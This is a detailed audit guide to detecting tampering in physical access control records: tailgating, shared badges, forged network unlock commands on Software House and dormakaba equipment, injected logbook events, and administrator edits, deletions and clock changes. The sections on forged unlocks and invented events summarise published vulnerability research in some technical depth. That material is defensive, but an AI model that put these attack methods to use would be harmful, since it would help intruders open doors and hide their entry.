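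The reviewer should also account for people who had a good reason to enter without using a badge. If the sensor is accurate, the visitor register lists 12 escorted visitors and a guard let in 3 employees who had forgotten their badges, 5 people remain unexplained. This step depends on a reliable visitor register, but in ASIS International's 2026 survey, 9% of security professionals said their organisations did not track visitors.

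If the sensor stores the time of each passage, the reviewer can match people to individual unlocks instead of comparing daily totals. The reviewer could then find cases where two people entered after one card read, or one person entered after two, even if the totals agreed. This works best at a quiet door. With 40 entries a day at Hall 3 and an error on 2% of passages, the sensor would cause less than one false flag a day on average, and the reviewer could check each one on video.

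### Entries and exits that don't match

A reviewer can also find tailgating from the badge records alone, if the tailgater later uses their own card. A card that has an exit but no entry, or a read at an inner door but none at the outer door, suggests that its holder got in without using it.

Mavroeidis, Vishi and Jøsang (2018), in *A Framework for Data-Driven Physical Security and Insider Threat Detection*, tested rules like these in staged incidents at the University of Oslo. In one, two employees, K and V, entered the building together at 22:41 on K's card. V went up to the ninth floor, used a third employee's passcode to open that employee's (P's) office at 22:45, and took a flash drive. V had planned to leave with K, but K had already gone, so V had to use V's own card to get out.

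The student investigating the incident knew only that somebody had broken into P's office. The badge records showed that V was the only person to leave the eighth or ninth floor afterwards, and that V had no recorded entry. V's device had connected to the university's Wi-Fi near the entrance. The student looked for card reads within 30 seconds of that connection and found one from K's card.

A more careful intruder might avoid V's mistake. If K had still been there to let V out, there would have been no record of V's card. P's passcode would still have opened an office on a night when P had no recorded entry to the building, but someone would have had to notice the discrepancy. The late hour also made it easier to identify who had let V in. At an entrance with 20 card reads a minute, a window of 30 seconds either side would contain about 20 reads, and any of those cardholders might have let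 V in.

Some mismatches will have innocent explanations. An escorted visitor may enter through a door the host unlocked and leave using a temporary badge. After a fire alarm, hundreds of people may leave through emergency exits without using a card, then return through doors that guards are holding open. The records will then contain entries before the alarm with no matching exits, and reads at inner doors after it with no new entries. The reviewer should get the times of alarms and drills and examine those periods separately, but still examine them, because an evacuation is also a good opportunity for an intruder to slip in.

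Mismatches also arise if the host lacks exit readers or lets people share an unlock at busy times. A reviewer at such a site may find so many mismatches that the test is useful only for a few inner doors. In the 2026 ASIS survey, 32% of security professionals were not confident that they could get an accurate headcount in an emergency.

### Badges that move together and hours that change

If somebody regularly scans an absent colleague's badge along with their own, the log will show the two badges seconds apart. Suppose employees each arrive once a day at a random time between 08:00 and 10:00. Two particular employees would arrive within five seconds of each other on about 0.14% of days. The chance of this happening at least three times in 20 working days is about 3 in a million.

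But 1,000 employees form 499,500 pairs, so about 1.5 pairs would reach three coincidences by chance. Four coincidences would be much stronger evidence, because only about 0.009 pairs would be expected to reach four by chance. Real arrivals aren't random, though. People share cars, get off the same train and walk in with friends, and the pairs this produces will far outnumber any caused by badge sharing.

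The reviewer can distinguish many cases of carpooling from badge sharing by tracing both cards further into the building. Two people who share a car will usually use different doors once inside and leave at slightly different times. An absent person's badge may have no reads after the front entrance, or may be read alongside the other badge at every door all day. Video can then show whether one person or two arrived.

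This test does not detect a badge that its owner has lent to a friend, because only one badge is moving. A sudden change in the owner's recorded hours might reveal the loan. If Marsh has arrived between 07:30 and 08:30 for six months and then starts to appear at 21:00, the reviewer should check the staff rota and ask Marsh's manager. A new shift, an urgent repair or a change in childcare would explain most cases.

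Attendance records can help confirm that a cardholder was at work, but they may not cover everyone. At the mail processing center, 1,055 of the 2,730 people with access were missing from the official attendance records. A data center's records might omit contractors and customers' technicians, who often have good reason to enter the server halls. If the borrower works the same shift as Marsh and uses the same doors, Marsh's hours won't change.

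## Doors opened by network command and events that never happened

Unlike a tailgater, who depends on someone else's card read, an intruder on the access control network may not need a card read at all, because a controller can also release a lock when it receives a command. The access server records door events from network messages. On some equipment an intruder can forge both the commands and the event messages, and so open a door without a card read or create a badge record of an entry that never happened.

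### Two routes to an unlocked door

In the conference slides *I'm the One Who Doesn't Knock*, Tomaschik compares two ways of opening a door controlled by equipment from Software House, a Johnson Controls brand. A small door module called the IP-ACM connects the reader and the lock to the network. When someone presents a card, the module sends the card's number to an iSTAR controller, which checks the permissions and replies that the module may unlock the door.

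A guard or administrator can also open the door by clicking a button. The access server sends the command to the iSTAR, which passes it to the module. The module receives an unlock message and switches the relay, just as it would if someone had used a card.

Hosts need to be able to open doors by network command to let in deliveries or people who have forgotten their cards. This becomes dangerous when the module or controller can't verify who sent the command.

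### Forged unlocks on Software House equipment

David Tomaschik, a security engineer at Google, was playing an intruder in an authorised exercise when the team found a patch panel (a board where network cables meet) in an area open to contractors. Its cables led to door equipment. The doors Tomaschik studied were Google's own, according to Sophos News (2018).

Every message on the cable began with the same 36 bytes, even though the product brochure advertised AES-256, a strong form of encryption. Tomaschik (2017) explained in the public disclosure that this happened because the equipment used one fixed key and one fixed starting value for every message.

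AES encrypts data in blocks of 16 bytes. In the mode that Software House used, each block depends on the one before it:

C₁ = E(P₁ ⊕ S)

C₂ = E(P₂ ⊕ C₁)

The sender combines each block of a message with the previous encrypted block, then encrypts the result. The first block has no predecessor, so the sender combines it with a starting value. If the key and starting value never change, the same command always produces the same encrypted message. An intruder can then record an unlock message on Monday and replay it on Friday without knowing the key, because it still decrypts correctly. OSDP's Secure Channel prevents this by using temporary keys for each session.

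The equipment also had no separate way to authenticate messages. It accepted any message that decrypted properly, so an intruder with the key could write new commands as well as replay old ones. Tomaschik found the key in the equipment's software.

The messages carried sequence numbers, and the door module did not accept new connections, so Tomaschik's working attack had to take over the existing connection between the module and the controller, continue from the current numbers and add an unlock command. The attack required access to the network that the two devices shared, but no card or password.

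An intruder could therefore open a door "without generating any log entry" of the unlock, and could also stop legitimate unlocks. Tomaschik does not explain why the entry was missing. The likely reason is that the forged command went straight to the door module, so the iSTAR had no unlock of its own to report.

Tomaschik reported the flaw to Software House on 19 July 2017 and published it on 18 December, after the company said it could not fix the existing hardware. The manufacturer's advisory, Johnson Controls' *Software House* (2018), confirms that the first-generation module, on sale from May 2016, can't run the necessary update. A second generation, available since February 2018, uses TLS, the protocol that protects web traffic, and does not have the flaw. Johnson Controls told owners of the old modules to put them on an isolated network.

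Johnson Controls places the flaw in the IP-ACM module, so a reviewer should check the model number on the module itself, not just the iSTAR software version. First-generation numbers begin with IP-ACM2 followed by a hyphen, and second-generation ones with IP-ACM2A. NVD describes the flaw as affecting iSTAR Ultra devices up to version 6.5.2.20569 when used with the IP-ACM, so a host with newer iSTAR software may believe that an update solved the problem.

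### Later flaws in iSTAR controllers

Replacing the modules does not remove every vulnerability, because CISA has since published several advisories on the iSTAR controllers. In July 2023 CISA reported that an unauthenticated user could log in to some models with administrator rights. CISA's *Johnson Controls Software House iStar Door Controller (Update A)* covers older controllers that do not authenticate the tool used to configure them. CISA's *Johnson Controls iSTAR Ultra, iSTAR Ultra SE, iSTAR Ultra G2* lists six flaws, and Vulners' *Johnson Controls iSTAR Ultra* (2025) includes CISA's notice of further flaws that could give an intruder full control of the device.

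| Published | Equipment | What an intruder could do | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | iSTAR Ultra, Ultra LT, Ultra G2 and Edge G2 | Log in as an administrator | Firmware 6.9.2 CU01 |
| June 2024, extended July 2025 | iSTAR Pro, Edge and eX, all versions; Ultra and Ultra LT before 6.6.B | Change settings without authentication | Replace the Pro, Edge and eX; update the others |
| August 2025 | iSTAR Ultra, Ultra SE, Ultra G2, Ultra G2 SE and Edge G2 | Modify the firmware | Firmware 6.9.3 for four of the flaws, though on some models it only reduces the risk; physical protection for the other two |
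| December 2025 | The same five models, before 6.9.3 | Modify the firmware and take full control | Firmware 6.9.3 |

Modified firmware is especially serious for a reviewer because the controller creates the badge records. Someone who can rewrite its software could presumably make it open a door without recording the event. Reid Wightman of the security firm Dragos, who reported the six flaws in the August 2025 advisory, also showed that the Ultra and Ultra SE did not check every part of their firmware at startup. When CISA published its 2024 and August 2025 advisories, it knew of no public exploitation of the flaws they described.

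The access server needs the same attention. On 23 July, CISA (2026) announced an advisory on C-CURE 9000, the server software that manages iSTAR controllers. According to viry.cz's *CVE-2026-21655*, which reproduces CISA's summary, the flaw affects versions up to 3.10.1 and could let an intruder on the network run their own code on the server. Johnson Controls' *Product Security Advisories* shows that the company revised its notice in October and published another on C-CURE 9000 on 5 November, so a version list prepared in the summer would already be out of date.

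### Opening doors on dormakaba's system

The most detailed public account of network attacks on doors concerns exos 9300, an access server from the Swiss company dormakaba. Large European companies use it, including energy providers and airport operators. In *Hands-Free Lockpicking*, Stockenreitner and Schober describe testing the system that their employer, the security firm SEC Consult, had installed in its Vienna office. When the firm moved out in 2023, they removed the equipment and rebuilt it as a test system. Starting in March 2024, they found more than 20 flaws, which they published on 26 January 2026.

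dormakaba has an older generation of controllers, K5, and a newer one, K7. The researchers used the ordinary administrator's program to release a door once and recorded the message that the access server sent to the controller. They then sent the same message from another computer on the network, and the relay switched again. The message was not encrypted and the controller did not check who had sent it. An intruder would need the controller's identifier, but the identifiers follow a pattern and are easy to guess.

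Stockenreitner and Schober report in *Multiple Critical Vulnerabilities in dormakaba Access Manager* that, besides unlocking a single door, an intruder could use the same interface to leave every connected door open, remove the requirement for an alarm system's approval, or reassign the controller's inputs and outputs.

dormakaba at first proposed to encrypt the connection with TLS. The researchers objected that this would not help, because an intruder could open an encrypted connection and send the same command. The solution was mutual TLS, in which each side also has to present a digital certificate. It is available on K7 controllers from firmware BAME 06.00, but the host has to configure it. K5 controllers are not powerful enough for mutual TLS. Hosts can protect them with IPsec, a different way of authenticating network traffic, although this too is off by default. SEC Consult recommends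 replacing them.

Mutual TLS fixed the vulnerability in a system that the researchers examined, but the controller accepts any certificate from an authority it trusts without checking whom the certificate belongs to. One compromised controller can therefore command all the others it can reach. If the host uses its general company authority, the controllers will also accept the certificate of every office computer registered on the company's Windows network. A reviewer should ask who issues the certificates and whether that authority issues certificates for anything else.

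Attackers could also open doors through the access server. Its program files contained usernames and passwords for built-in accounts on the service that shows guards a live plan of the building. Anyone who extracted a password and could reach the server over the network could log in and open any door. dormakaba fixed this in version 4.4.1.

Stockenreitner and Schober do not say whether exos 9300 recorded any of these openings. A reviewer at a dormakaba site can partly check this by asking the host to release a test door from the administrator's program, then looking for the release in the raw events and the operator's name in the administrator log. A command sent directly to a controller bypasses the access server, so even if the controller reports the release, the administrator log probably won't contain a matching command. Releases without a matching operator command are worth looking for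 on any system.

### Invented events and false door status

The access server had its own unprotected interface, which controllers use to report events. *Multiple Critical Vulnerabilities in dormakaba Kaba exos 9300*, by Stockenreitner and Schober, describes sending the server an event that no controller had produced. The server added it to the access logbook without checking whether it was valid. The sender could choose the card number, the reader and the time, including a time in the past or future.

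Intruders could also choose how the supposed cardholder appeared to have identified themselves, using one code for a successful card read, another for a PIN and another for a biometric check. An intruder could have recorded Marsh entering Hall 3 with a matching fingerprint on a day when Marsh was at home. At a site with this flaw, a log entry showing a fingerprint match is no better evidence than any other entry.

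The same interface exposed the PINs of enrolled cards. An intruder could therefore have obtained Marsh's PIN and used it with a cloned card. The log would then attribute a real event to the wrong person instead of recording an event that never happened.

Another service on the server accepted any door status without authentication. The researchers used it to make the guards' screen show a shut door as released and open. The false status remained until the next update arrived, genuine or not. An intruder might have used the same method to make an open door look closed. In the researchers' test the message changed only the display, but dormakaba told them that the service could open doors too. The service was written for a product, now more than 20 years old, that let people open doors with Symbian phones. Version 4.4.0 fixed the flaw.

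exos 9300 generated the password for one of its database accounts by a predictable method. Someone with access to the server could calculate the password, then read most tables and change many of them. This could let them edit stored records, which administrators can also do with their ordinary rights.

### What each attack requires

| Attack | What the intruder needs | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Forged unlock to a Software House door module | Access to the network between module and controller, and the key from the software | Second-generation module |
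| Unlock command to a dormakaba controller | Network access to the controller, and its identifier | K7 with BAME 06.00 and mutual TLS configured; IPsec or replacement for K5 |
| Unlock through a built-in dormakaba account | Network access to the access server, and the account's password | exos 9300 version 4.4.1 |
| False door status | Network access to the access server | Version 4.4.0 |
| Invented access event | Network access to the access server | Version 4.4.0 with K7 controllers; otherwise manual steps |
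| Derived database password | Access to the server itself | Manual steps in every version |

Almost all of these attacks require access to the network, as dormakaba has stressed. The company told SecurityWeek, as reported in *Access System Flaws Enabled Hackers to Unlock Doors at Major European Firms*, that exploitation "would only be possible from within the customer's own protected network". It also said that a few thousand customers were potentially affected, a small number of them with high security needs, and that it knew of no case of the flaws being exploited.

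Stockenreitner and Schober found the network less protected than this suggests. Using public search services, they found a few dozen dormakaba controllers directly reachable from the internet, which they suspect were misconfigured or forgotten test systems. They also saw controllers installed outside secure areas, including some under benches in the check-in area of a large European airport. Fingerprint readers can also expose the network. If a host adds one beside a door for extra security and connects it to the internal network, anyone who unscrews it from the wall can reach the network cable behind it.

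dormakaba's argument that an attacker needs network access concerns outsiders. The host's own network staff are already inside the protected network, so the argument excludes very few of the people who matter to a reviewer checking whether the host has been honest.

### Comparing door openings with card reads

The most useful test for a forged unlock starts with the door-position contact. The reviewer lists every opening it registered and checks the preceding seconds for a recorded cause, such as a granted read, an exit-button event or a release by a guard. In this invented example from Hall 3 East, one opening has no recorded cause.

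| Time | Event | Card number |
|---|---|---|
| 02:58:10 | Granted | 40718 |
| 02:58:12 | Door opened | none |
| 02:58:17 | Door closed | none |
| 03:21:40 | Door opened | none |
| 03:21:46 | Door closed | none |

Somebody may have used a mechanical key at 03:21, or left using an exit button that the system doesn't record. The key register and a test of the button can help rule these out. If neither explains the opening, the reviewer should ask for video and network logs from that minute.

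The reviewer needs a record of every door opening, not only the "door forced" alarms. A forged release command can make the controller treat the opening as expected, so it may raise no alarm. Some systems don't store ordinary openings. The host can turn on that logging, but the test can't be applied to the period before it was on.

The test works poorly at a door with an unrecorded exit button, because every departure looks unexplained. It also works poorly at busy doors, where a forged opening is likely to follow a genuine read by chance. Suppose the reviewer accepts any opening within 10 seconds after a granted read. If Hall 3 has 40 reads a day at random times, those periods cover at most 400 of the day's 86,400 seconds, so a forged opening at a random moment has less than a 0.5% chance of falling in one. At an entrance with 20 reads a minute, the chance is about 96%. An intruder who can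 watch the door can also wait for a genuine read.

The same data can reveal invented events if the reviewer looks for granted reads with no opening afterwards. When an intruder adds an entry for Marsh to the logbook, the door does not move. But real reads can also lack a matching opening, because people sometimes present a card and walk away, and the contact may register only one opening when several people each present a card and go through together. A lone grant without an opening is therefore more suspicious at 03:00 than during the morning rush.

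All of this assumes that the contact's reports are genuine. On the Software House link that Tomaschik studied, door-status messages travelled over the same connection as the unlock commands. An intruder who controlled that connection could probably have withheld the message that the door had opened. On dormakaba's controllers, an intruder could reassign inputs, which might disconnect the contact from the door it was meant to monitor. The reviewer would then find no record of the door opening.

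An intruder could also use false status messages to support an invented entry, by reporting the door opening that should follow the access grant. It isn't clear whether this would have worked on exos 9300, because Stockenreitner and Schober showed that false messages changed the current status on screen but don't say whether the system also stored an opening in its history. A reviewer can still compare the recorded openings with footage from a camera on a separate network, which the intruder would have to attack as well.

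### Events with odd numbers or in the wrong order

An intruder who adds a fake event has to choose a time for it, but may not control when the access server stores it. If the export includes the database's row numbers, the reviewer can sort by them and look for times that jump backwards, as in this invented example.

| Row number | Event time | Door | Card number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,210 | 21 March, 10:14:02 | Hall 3 East | 51102 |
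| 500,211 | 9 March, 02:14:09 | Hall 3 East | 40718 |
| 500,212 | 21 March, 10:14:31 | Hall 3 East | 38855 |

The server stored the entry for card 40718 twelve days after its supposed date. A controller that had lost its connection could send old events late. GCVE, a vulnerability database, carries a December 2025 CISA advisory warning that some iSTAR controllers may fail to reconnect after a certificate expires. But a controller offline for twelve days would send twelve days of events together, after an event showing that it was back online. A lost connection therefore doesn't explain a single old event between two current ones from the same door.

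Events dated in the future are easier to judge, since a wrong clock is almost the only innocent cause. But they are easy to miss because an export normally ends on the day of the visit, so the reviewer should ask for an export with no end date.

Events on exos 9300 also carry a transaction number. The researchers set it to zero in their published example, and the server accepted the event. They do not say what numbers genuine events carry, or whether the number would reveal an invented event. The reviewer can check what genuine events carry by making several reads at one door and asking the host to show the stored numbers, if the system keeps them. If the numbers count upwards, a zero, a repeat or a gap is worth investigating, but if they are all zero, they won't help identify invented events.

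An intruder can defeat these checks by creating a false event at the time it supposedly happens, so that its time and row number agree. Transaction numbers are harder to fake, but dormakaba's messages were unencrypted by default, and an intruder who could read them might use the next number in the sequence. The next genuine event would then have the same number, and a reviewer would know that one of the two was false. An intruder who can write to the database may be able to avoid this duplication too.

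A false event sent straight to the server should also be missing from the controller's memory. dormakaba's controllers keep a local database with a table called Events, though Stockenreitner and Schober do not describe what it holds. On K5 controllers with firmware older than XAMB 04.06.212, an exported copy of the database sometimes stayed on the device, where anyone on the network could download it without a password. The copy includes cardholders' PINs, so the reviewer should ask the host for only the events and for confirmation that the copy is no longer on the controller.

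### Checking versions and manual fixes

The reviewer can compare the installed versions with the makers' and CISA's advisories in an afternoon, but an up-to-date version number does not prove that every flaw is fixed. The SEC Consult advisory on exos 9300 names 4.4.1 as the fixed version, but Stockenreitner and Schober's longer account lists the derivable database password among the flaws that need a manual step in every version. The reviewer should ask for dated evidence of that step, such as a change ticket from the installer, and of the mutual TLS configuration.

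The version installed on the day of the visit is little help in judging older records. If a host installed 4.4.1 in February 2026, an intruder could still have added a false event in 2025, or added one in January 2026 and dated it 2023. The reviewer can use the update history to find out when each opportunity ended, but not whether anyone used it.

Published advisories also lag behind the discovery of flaws. SEC Consult discovered the first dormakaba flaws in March 2024 but waited 22 months to publish them while dormakaba worked on fixes. During that time, a reviewer who checked every public advisory would have found nothing wrong with the system. If an intruder has modified a controller's firmware, the controller may also report a false version.

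### Checking network separation

CISA advises owners to keep control systems off the internet, behind firewalls and apart from the business network. The reviewer should ask for the network diagram and firewall rules, then have the host's engineer test them. The engineer connects a laptop to the office network, the guest network and the socket behind an outdoor fingerprint reader, and tries to reach a controller and the access server from each. Every attempt should fail. The engineer should test only whether a connection is possible, without sending any commands to the doors.

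Controllers also need to be separated from each other on the network. Stockenreitner and Schober report that in almost all the installations they have seen, the controllers for visitor areas shared a network with those for more sensitive areas, without adequate barriers. An intruder who reached the controller near reception could then attack the one for the server room. At a site with mutual TLS, the engineer should also try to connect from an ordinary company computer, using its normal certificate, to see whether the controllers accept it.

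These tests show only how the network was set up on the day they were run. The host may have added the firewall recently, so the reviewer should ask when each rule took effect and request the firewall's logs for the period under review. Those logs may show an unfamiliar computer contacting a controller just before an unexplained opening, and an intruder could not remove that evidence by faking a door's status. They won't show traffic that stayed inside the access control network, where the host's administrators and any compromised controller already are.

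## Testing for edits to the access database

Administrators can change badge records using their normal permissions, whereas an intruder needs a software flaw to forge one over the network. Administrators often also run the exports, keep the backups and maintain the log of their own changes. A reviewer therefore needs copies of the data that the administrators could not have edited.

### Four kinds of edit

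An administrator can give a card access to a room and withdraw it afterwards, or assign the card's number to another person. They can also delete or change stored events, or change a clock so that the system stores new events with the wrong time.

Changes made through the access control program should appear in the administrator log if it records that kind of change. Direct edits to the database usually bypass the log.

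| Edit | Through the program | Outside the program |
|---|---|---|
| Give access, then withdraw it | Two changes to the cardholder's permissions | Normally no entry, but the controller still has to receive the new permission |
| Assign a card number to someone else | A change to the card or cardholder | Normally no entry |
| Delete or change events | Normally only bulk deletion, by archiving or purging old events | Any single event, normally with no entry |
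| Change a clock | An entry, if the administrator sets a controller's clock from the program | Normally no entry, if they change the time on the server or the source it takes its time from |

Direct changes to the database can be ordinary maintenance. Software House's *TroubleshootIng Auth in C•CURE*, a support article, describes how administrators can disable certain operator accounts by running a statement on the database. LenelS2's *System Administration*, a list of support articles, includes one for an archiving error that users fix with a database query. A reviewer who finds a direct connection to the database should ask for the support ticket before suspecting tampering.

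The reviewer should also ask who can connect directly to the database. The host's general database staff and the installer may be able to, though neither appears on the access control system's list of operators. Stockenreitner and Schober showed that on dormakaba's exos 9300, anyone on the server who calculated the database password could also connect. Most database products can log connections and changes, but the host has to turn this logging on, and a database administrator may be able to turn it off.

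### What two administrator logs record

Jones and colleagues based their model on two systems, OnGuard and C-CURE 9000. Both record a wide range of changes, but in different amounts of detail.

Entries in OnGuard's administrator log are called user transactions. LenelS2's *How do I use the text field filter for user transaction reports* lists the actions and objects they can include. The actions include Modify, Delete, Export, SetClock and Archive Purged, and the objects include badges, cardholders' access levels and archiving settings. LenelS2 says the best way to find a particular change is usually to search for the name of whatever changed, such as the cardholder. That works if the reviewer already suspects something about a particular cardholder. Searching by action, starting with clock changes and purges, is better for finding unknown edits.

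The list does not show how much each entry contains. Honeywell's *Enhanced Audit Reports* describes an OnGuard add-on that tracks changes to cardholder and hardware tables in more detail than the standard reports, which suggests that the standard entries leave something out. To find out what, the reviewer can ask the host to change a test cardholder's name, card number and permissions, then read the three entries. Each should show the old and new values, not only that somebody edited the record.

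The help page *Audit and Journal* explains that C-CURE keeps configuration changes in an audit log and door activity in a separate journal. Another help page, *System variables for the Audit Log*, shows that the audit log does not record changes to individual fields by default. The missing details include changes to a cardholder's cards and clearances, C-CURE's term for permissions. A reviewer might therefore learn that an operator edited Marsh's record at 02:10 without learning that the edit gave Marsh access to Hall 3. Turning on field-level logging does not recover earlier details, so the reviewer should ask when the host turned it on.

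By default, C-CURE keeps audit entries for 728 days or until there are 1,000,000 of them (500,000 on the smaller SQL Express database). A scheduled action can then delete the oldest entries. The host can shorten the period to 30 days. *System variables for the Unified Journal Category* gives the defaults for badge records as 365 days and 5,000,000 messages. A site that produces more than about 13,700 messages a day will reach the 5,000,000-message limit first, and these messages include much more than card reads.

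An administrator could delete badge records by lowering the limit for automatic cleanup, waiting for the nightly run and then raising the limit again. Changes to the cleanup settings take effect immediately, without a restart. This is a clumsy way to hide one event, because the cleanup removes whole volumes, which each cover up to 30 days on a full SQL Server installation. The cleanup also makes a backup before it deletes anything, so a host that says "the system deleted it automatically" should still have the backup, and the reviewer should ask for it.

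According to LenelS2's *What is the process of archiving, and how does it work?*, OnGuard's archiving moves both events and user transactions out of the main database into text files or, since version 7.0, optionally into an archive database. The administrator log can therefore leave the system along with the events it would help explain. The host can load the archived data into a temporary table and run reports on it.

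At either kind of site, the reviewer should get a list of the operators who can archive or purge. It is a bad sign if the same people can also edit cardholder records and nobody else receives a copy of the log.

### A built-in account in PremiSys

The administrator log is also less useful if several people can use the same account, or the software has an account that the host does not know about. Researchers at the security firm Tenable found such an unknown account in PremiSys, an access control system from IDenticard. Nextgov's *Researchers* (2019) reported that IDenticard's customers included US federal agencies, among them the Executive Office of the President.

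Tenable's *Multiple Zero Days in PremiSys IDenticard Access Control System* (2019) describes a username and password, built into the software, that gave administrator access over the network. Customers could not change them. An intruder who knew them could copy or alter the badge database.

Tenable's formal advisory, *Multiple Premisys Identicard Vulnerabilities*, adds that PremiSys installed its database with a default password that customers could change only with IDenticard's help. PremiSys also protected backups with a password stored in the program. An intruder could open and edit a backup, and the false data would enter the live system when the host next restored from it.

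Tenable tested PremiSys version 3.1.190 and published its findings in January 2019, after several months trying to reach IDenticard. The company later fixed the backup password in version 4.2 and said an earlier release had already dealt with the built-in account. The advisory does not list a fixed version for the database password, so a reviewer at a PremiSys site should ask whether IDenticard has changed it for the site's host. Tenable described what an intruder could do but did not report that anyone had done it.

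On any system, the reviewer can list every account name in the administrator log and in the database, then match each one to a current or former employee, a supplier or a documented piece of software. An account that nobody can explain deserves attention even if it has done nothing unusual. This check will miss a person who borrowed a colleague's login, or an account whose changes the system does not log.

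### Brief permissions, reassigned cards and changed clocks

In the earlier example, an administrator gives card 40718 access to Hall 3 for ten minutes. If the administrator log has the details, the reviewer can search it for permissions reversed within a day and check whether the card was used between the two changes.

If the log lacks the details, a reviewer can compare each granted entry with the permissions in the nightly backups before and after it. If neither backup allows card 40718 into Hall 3, yet the controller let it in at 02:14, somebody probably changed the permission temporarily, although the controller may also have been using an old copy of the permissions. A computer can check a year of entries to Hall 3 this way in seconds. Comparing the backups only with one another would almost certainly miss a ten-minute permission, which has only a 0.7% chance of being in force when a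 daily backup runs.

An administrator can avoid this test by leaving the permission in place for a week. In that case, the reviewer has to ask who approved the permission and why.

An administrator can also exploit a system that looks up names only when someone runs a report. In a hypothetical example, the administrator moves card 40718 from Marsh to a colleague, Lind, just before the reviewer's visit. The export then shows Lind instead of Marsh entering Hall 3 in March. The administrator moves the card back the next day.

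The reviewer can catch this with the signed card issue forms. For every card that opened Hall 3 in the period, the reviewer checks the cardholder history for the holder on the relevant date and compares that name with the one on the form. If 60 cards opened the hall, this takes five hours at five minutes per card. Ideally, the badge office keeps the forms and the database administrators have no access to them. The comparison is much weaker evidence if the forms are scans on the same server or if the badge office fills them in from the database.

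If an administrator sets a controller's clock back four hours at 22:00, lets a friend in at 22:05 and corrects the clock at 22:10, the friend's entry will appear at 18:05, during a normal shift. Any other events from that controller's doors during those ten minutes will also appear four hours early. A reviewer who sorts the events by row number will see the whole group out of time order by the same amount. At a quiet site, the group may contain only the friend's entry, which would look much like an invented event.

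C-CURE can flag messages with implausibly old dates, but the default threshold is 365 days and the host cannot set it below 90 days, so a four-hour change would never trigger the flag.

### Gaps in event numbers

In an invented example, an export of numbered events from the whole building starts at event 88,201 and ends at event 93,200. The number of rows should be:

93,200 − 88,201 + 1 = 5,000

The file has 4,997 rows, so three are missing. The reviewer sorts by number and finds the gap.

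| Event number | Time on 9 March | Door |
|---|---|---|
| 90,416 | 02:11:37 | Hall 2 West |
| 90,417 | 02:13:58 | Hall 3 East |
| 90,421 | 02:19:20 | Loading dock |

If the events on either side of the gap arrived promptly, the server assigned the missing numbers between 02:13:58 and 02:19:20. The reviewer can then request video and controller events from every door for that period of less than six minutes.

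This test cannot find events missing from either end of the export. If somebody deleted events 93,201 to 93,203, the file would still look complete. Each export should therefore overlap with the one before it.

Someone with access to the database can also hide the gap by subtracting three from every later row number, so 90,421 becomes 90,418 and 93,200 becomes 93,197. The 4,997 remaining rows then run from 88,201 to 93,197 without a break. The person would also have to reset the database's counter, or the next event would be number 93,201 and the gap would reappear there.

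This person has renumbered 2,780 other events to hide three deletions. If the reviewer recorded the hash of an export made before the deletions, a new export of the same events will have a different hash. Both hashes should cover only the event rows, with the same columns in the same order.

Recording a separate hash for each day is better. Renumbering would change the hash for 9 March and for every later day covered by the earlier export, so the first mismatch shows where to look. Someone more careful might replace the missing events with three routine ones, such as a door closing, which would keep the numbering intact and change only the hash for 9 March.

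Daily hashes are also useful if privacy rules prevent the reviewer from keeping the export, because the reviewer can keep the hashes while the host keeps the file. In a dispute, the host must produce a file that matches the hashes. If the host says it has lost the original, the reviewer can show that the events for, say, 9 March have changed, but can't recover the original entries.

Most gaps in event numbers probably have ordinary causes. Databases often reserve numbers in advance and skip the unused ones after a restart, and a failed write can use up a number without storing an event.

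Some faults lose events without leaving a gap in the event numbers, because the server numbers only the events it receives. Schneider Electric says some of its Andover Continuum controllers lose their stored events if they reset after a power failure, while others have a battery that preserves the events for up to 30 days. Software House's *C•CURE 9000*, a list of support articles, warns that a vulnerability scan can take iSTAR Edge G1 and eX controllers offline until somebody restarts them.

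| Innocent cause | What the reviewer sees | What could confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Archiving or automatic cleanup | A large block of the oldest events is missing | The archive or backup |
| An export filter | Many small gaps | A new export without the filter |
| A database restart | One jump, sometimes of hundreds or thousands | The server's restart history |
| A failed write | Usually one missing number | The database's error log |
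| A controller that lost its memory | No gap in the numbers, but a quiet period at its doors | A controller restart and a record of the power failure |
| A scan that disconnected a controller | A quiet period, or a batch of late events | The scan schedule |

In the example, three consecutive numbers are missing. A server restart between 02:13 and 02:19 could explain the gap. If the host offers that explanation without a restart record, the reviewer should keep looking.

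### Comparing the controller with the server

A controller's memory can contain an event that somebody has deleted from the access server. The reviewer should compare the controller's memory with the server's log early in the visit, before newer events overwrite older ones in the controller.

| Controller | Server | Possible explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Has the event | Does not have it | Somebody deleted it, or it never arrived |
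| Does not have it | Has the event | Somebody invented it, or the controller has overwritten its copy |
| Marsh's card at 02:14 | Marsh's card at 09:14 | Somebody changed the time, or the two use different time zones |
| Card 40718 | Card 51102 | Somebody changed the card number, or the two store it in different formats |

Controllers vary widely in how many events they can store. The Mercury LP1502, which can handle four readers, stores 50,000 (HID, 2022), and the newer MP1502 stores 500,000 (Mercury, 2024). At 500 events a day, counting door openings and alarms as well as card reads, the older model could hold 100 days of events and the newer one nearly three years.

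A controller with a large memory does not always keep a second copy of every event. LenelS2 also makes a smaller system called NetBox, whose controllers can store 20,000 or 100,000 events depending on their generation. According to LenelS2, they write to this memory while they are disconnected from the central unit and send it everything when they reconnect. They may therefore hold no events from a day when the connection didn't drop. The reviewer can check any model by making a test read and asking the installer to look for it in the controller's memory the next morning.

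NetBox also stores late events under the time it received them, not the time they happened. If a controller is offline from 02:05 to 05:30, the record of someone entering at 02:14 will show a time of about 05:30. A reviewer who does not know this could think the record was tampered with, or fail to match it with the video.

Some makers provide a way to read the device's memory. DMP's *Panel Event Buffer Reports* (2025) describes a report that draws up to 45 days of events from the control panel itself and can be limited to door access. Axis' *Event logger service* describes how software can request events from a chosen period, up to 1,000 at a time, using row numbers to fetch the next batch. For other products, the installer may need a special tool, so the reviewer should ask before the visit.

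The comparison fails if someone has also erased the controller's memory, but an empty memory should have an explanation. acre's hardware manual *Controllers* says that Mercury's LP controllers keep their events in battery-backed memory, so a short power cut should not erase them. BluB0X's *Mercury Commands and Codes* lists messages that Mercury controllers send when they start up, lose or regain contact with the server, or store more than a set number of events. If the controller for Hall 3 has no events from before last Tuesday, and there is no start-up message or maintenance record from that day, the reviewer should ask who had access to the controller.

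### Comparing backups with the current records

Backups go back further than most controllers. The reviewer should ask the host to restore an old one to a separate computer, never over the live system, and then look for three differences:

- events in the backup that are missing from the current records
- events that differ between the two
- events in the current records that date from before the backup but are not in it

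The last group will include any event that was added later, but it will also include genuine events from a controller that was offline when the backup ran. The reviewer can check for these against the controller's connection history.

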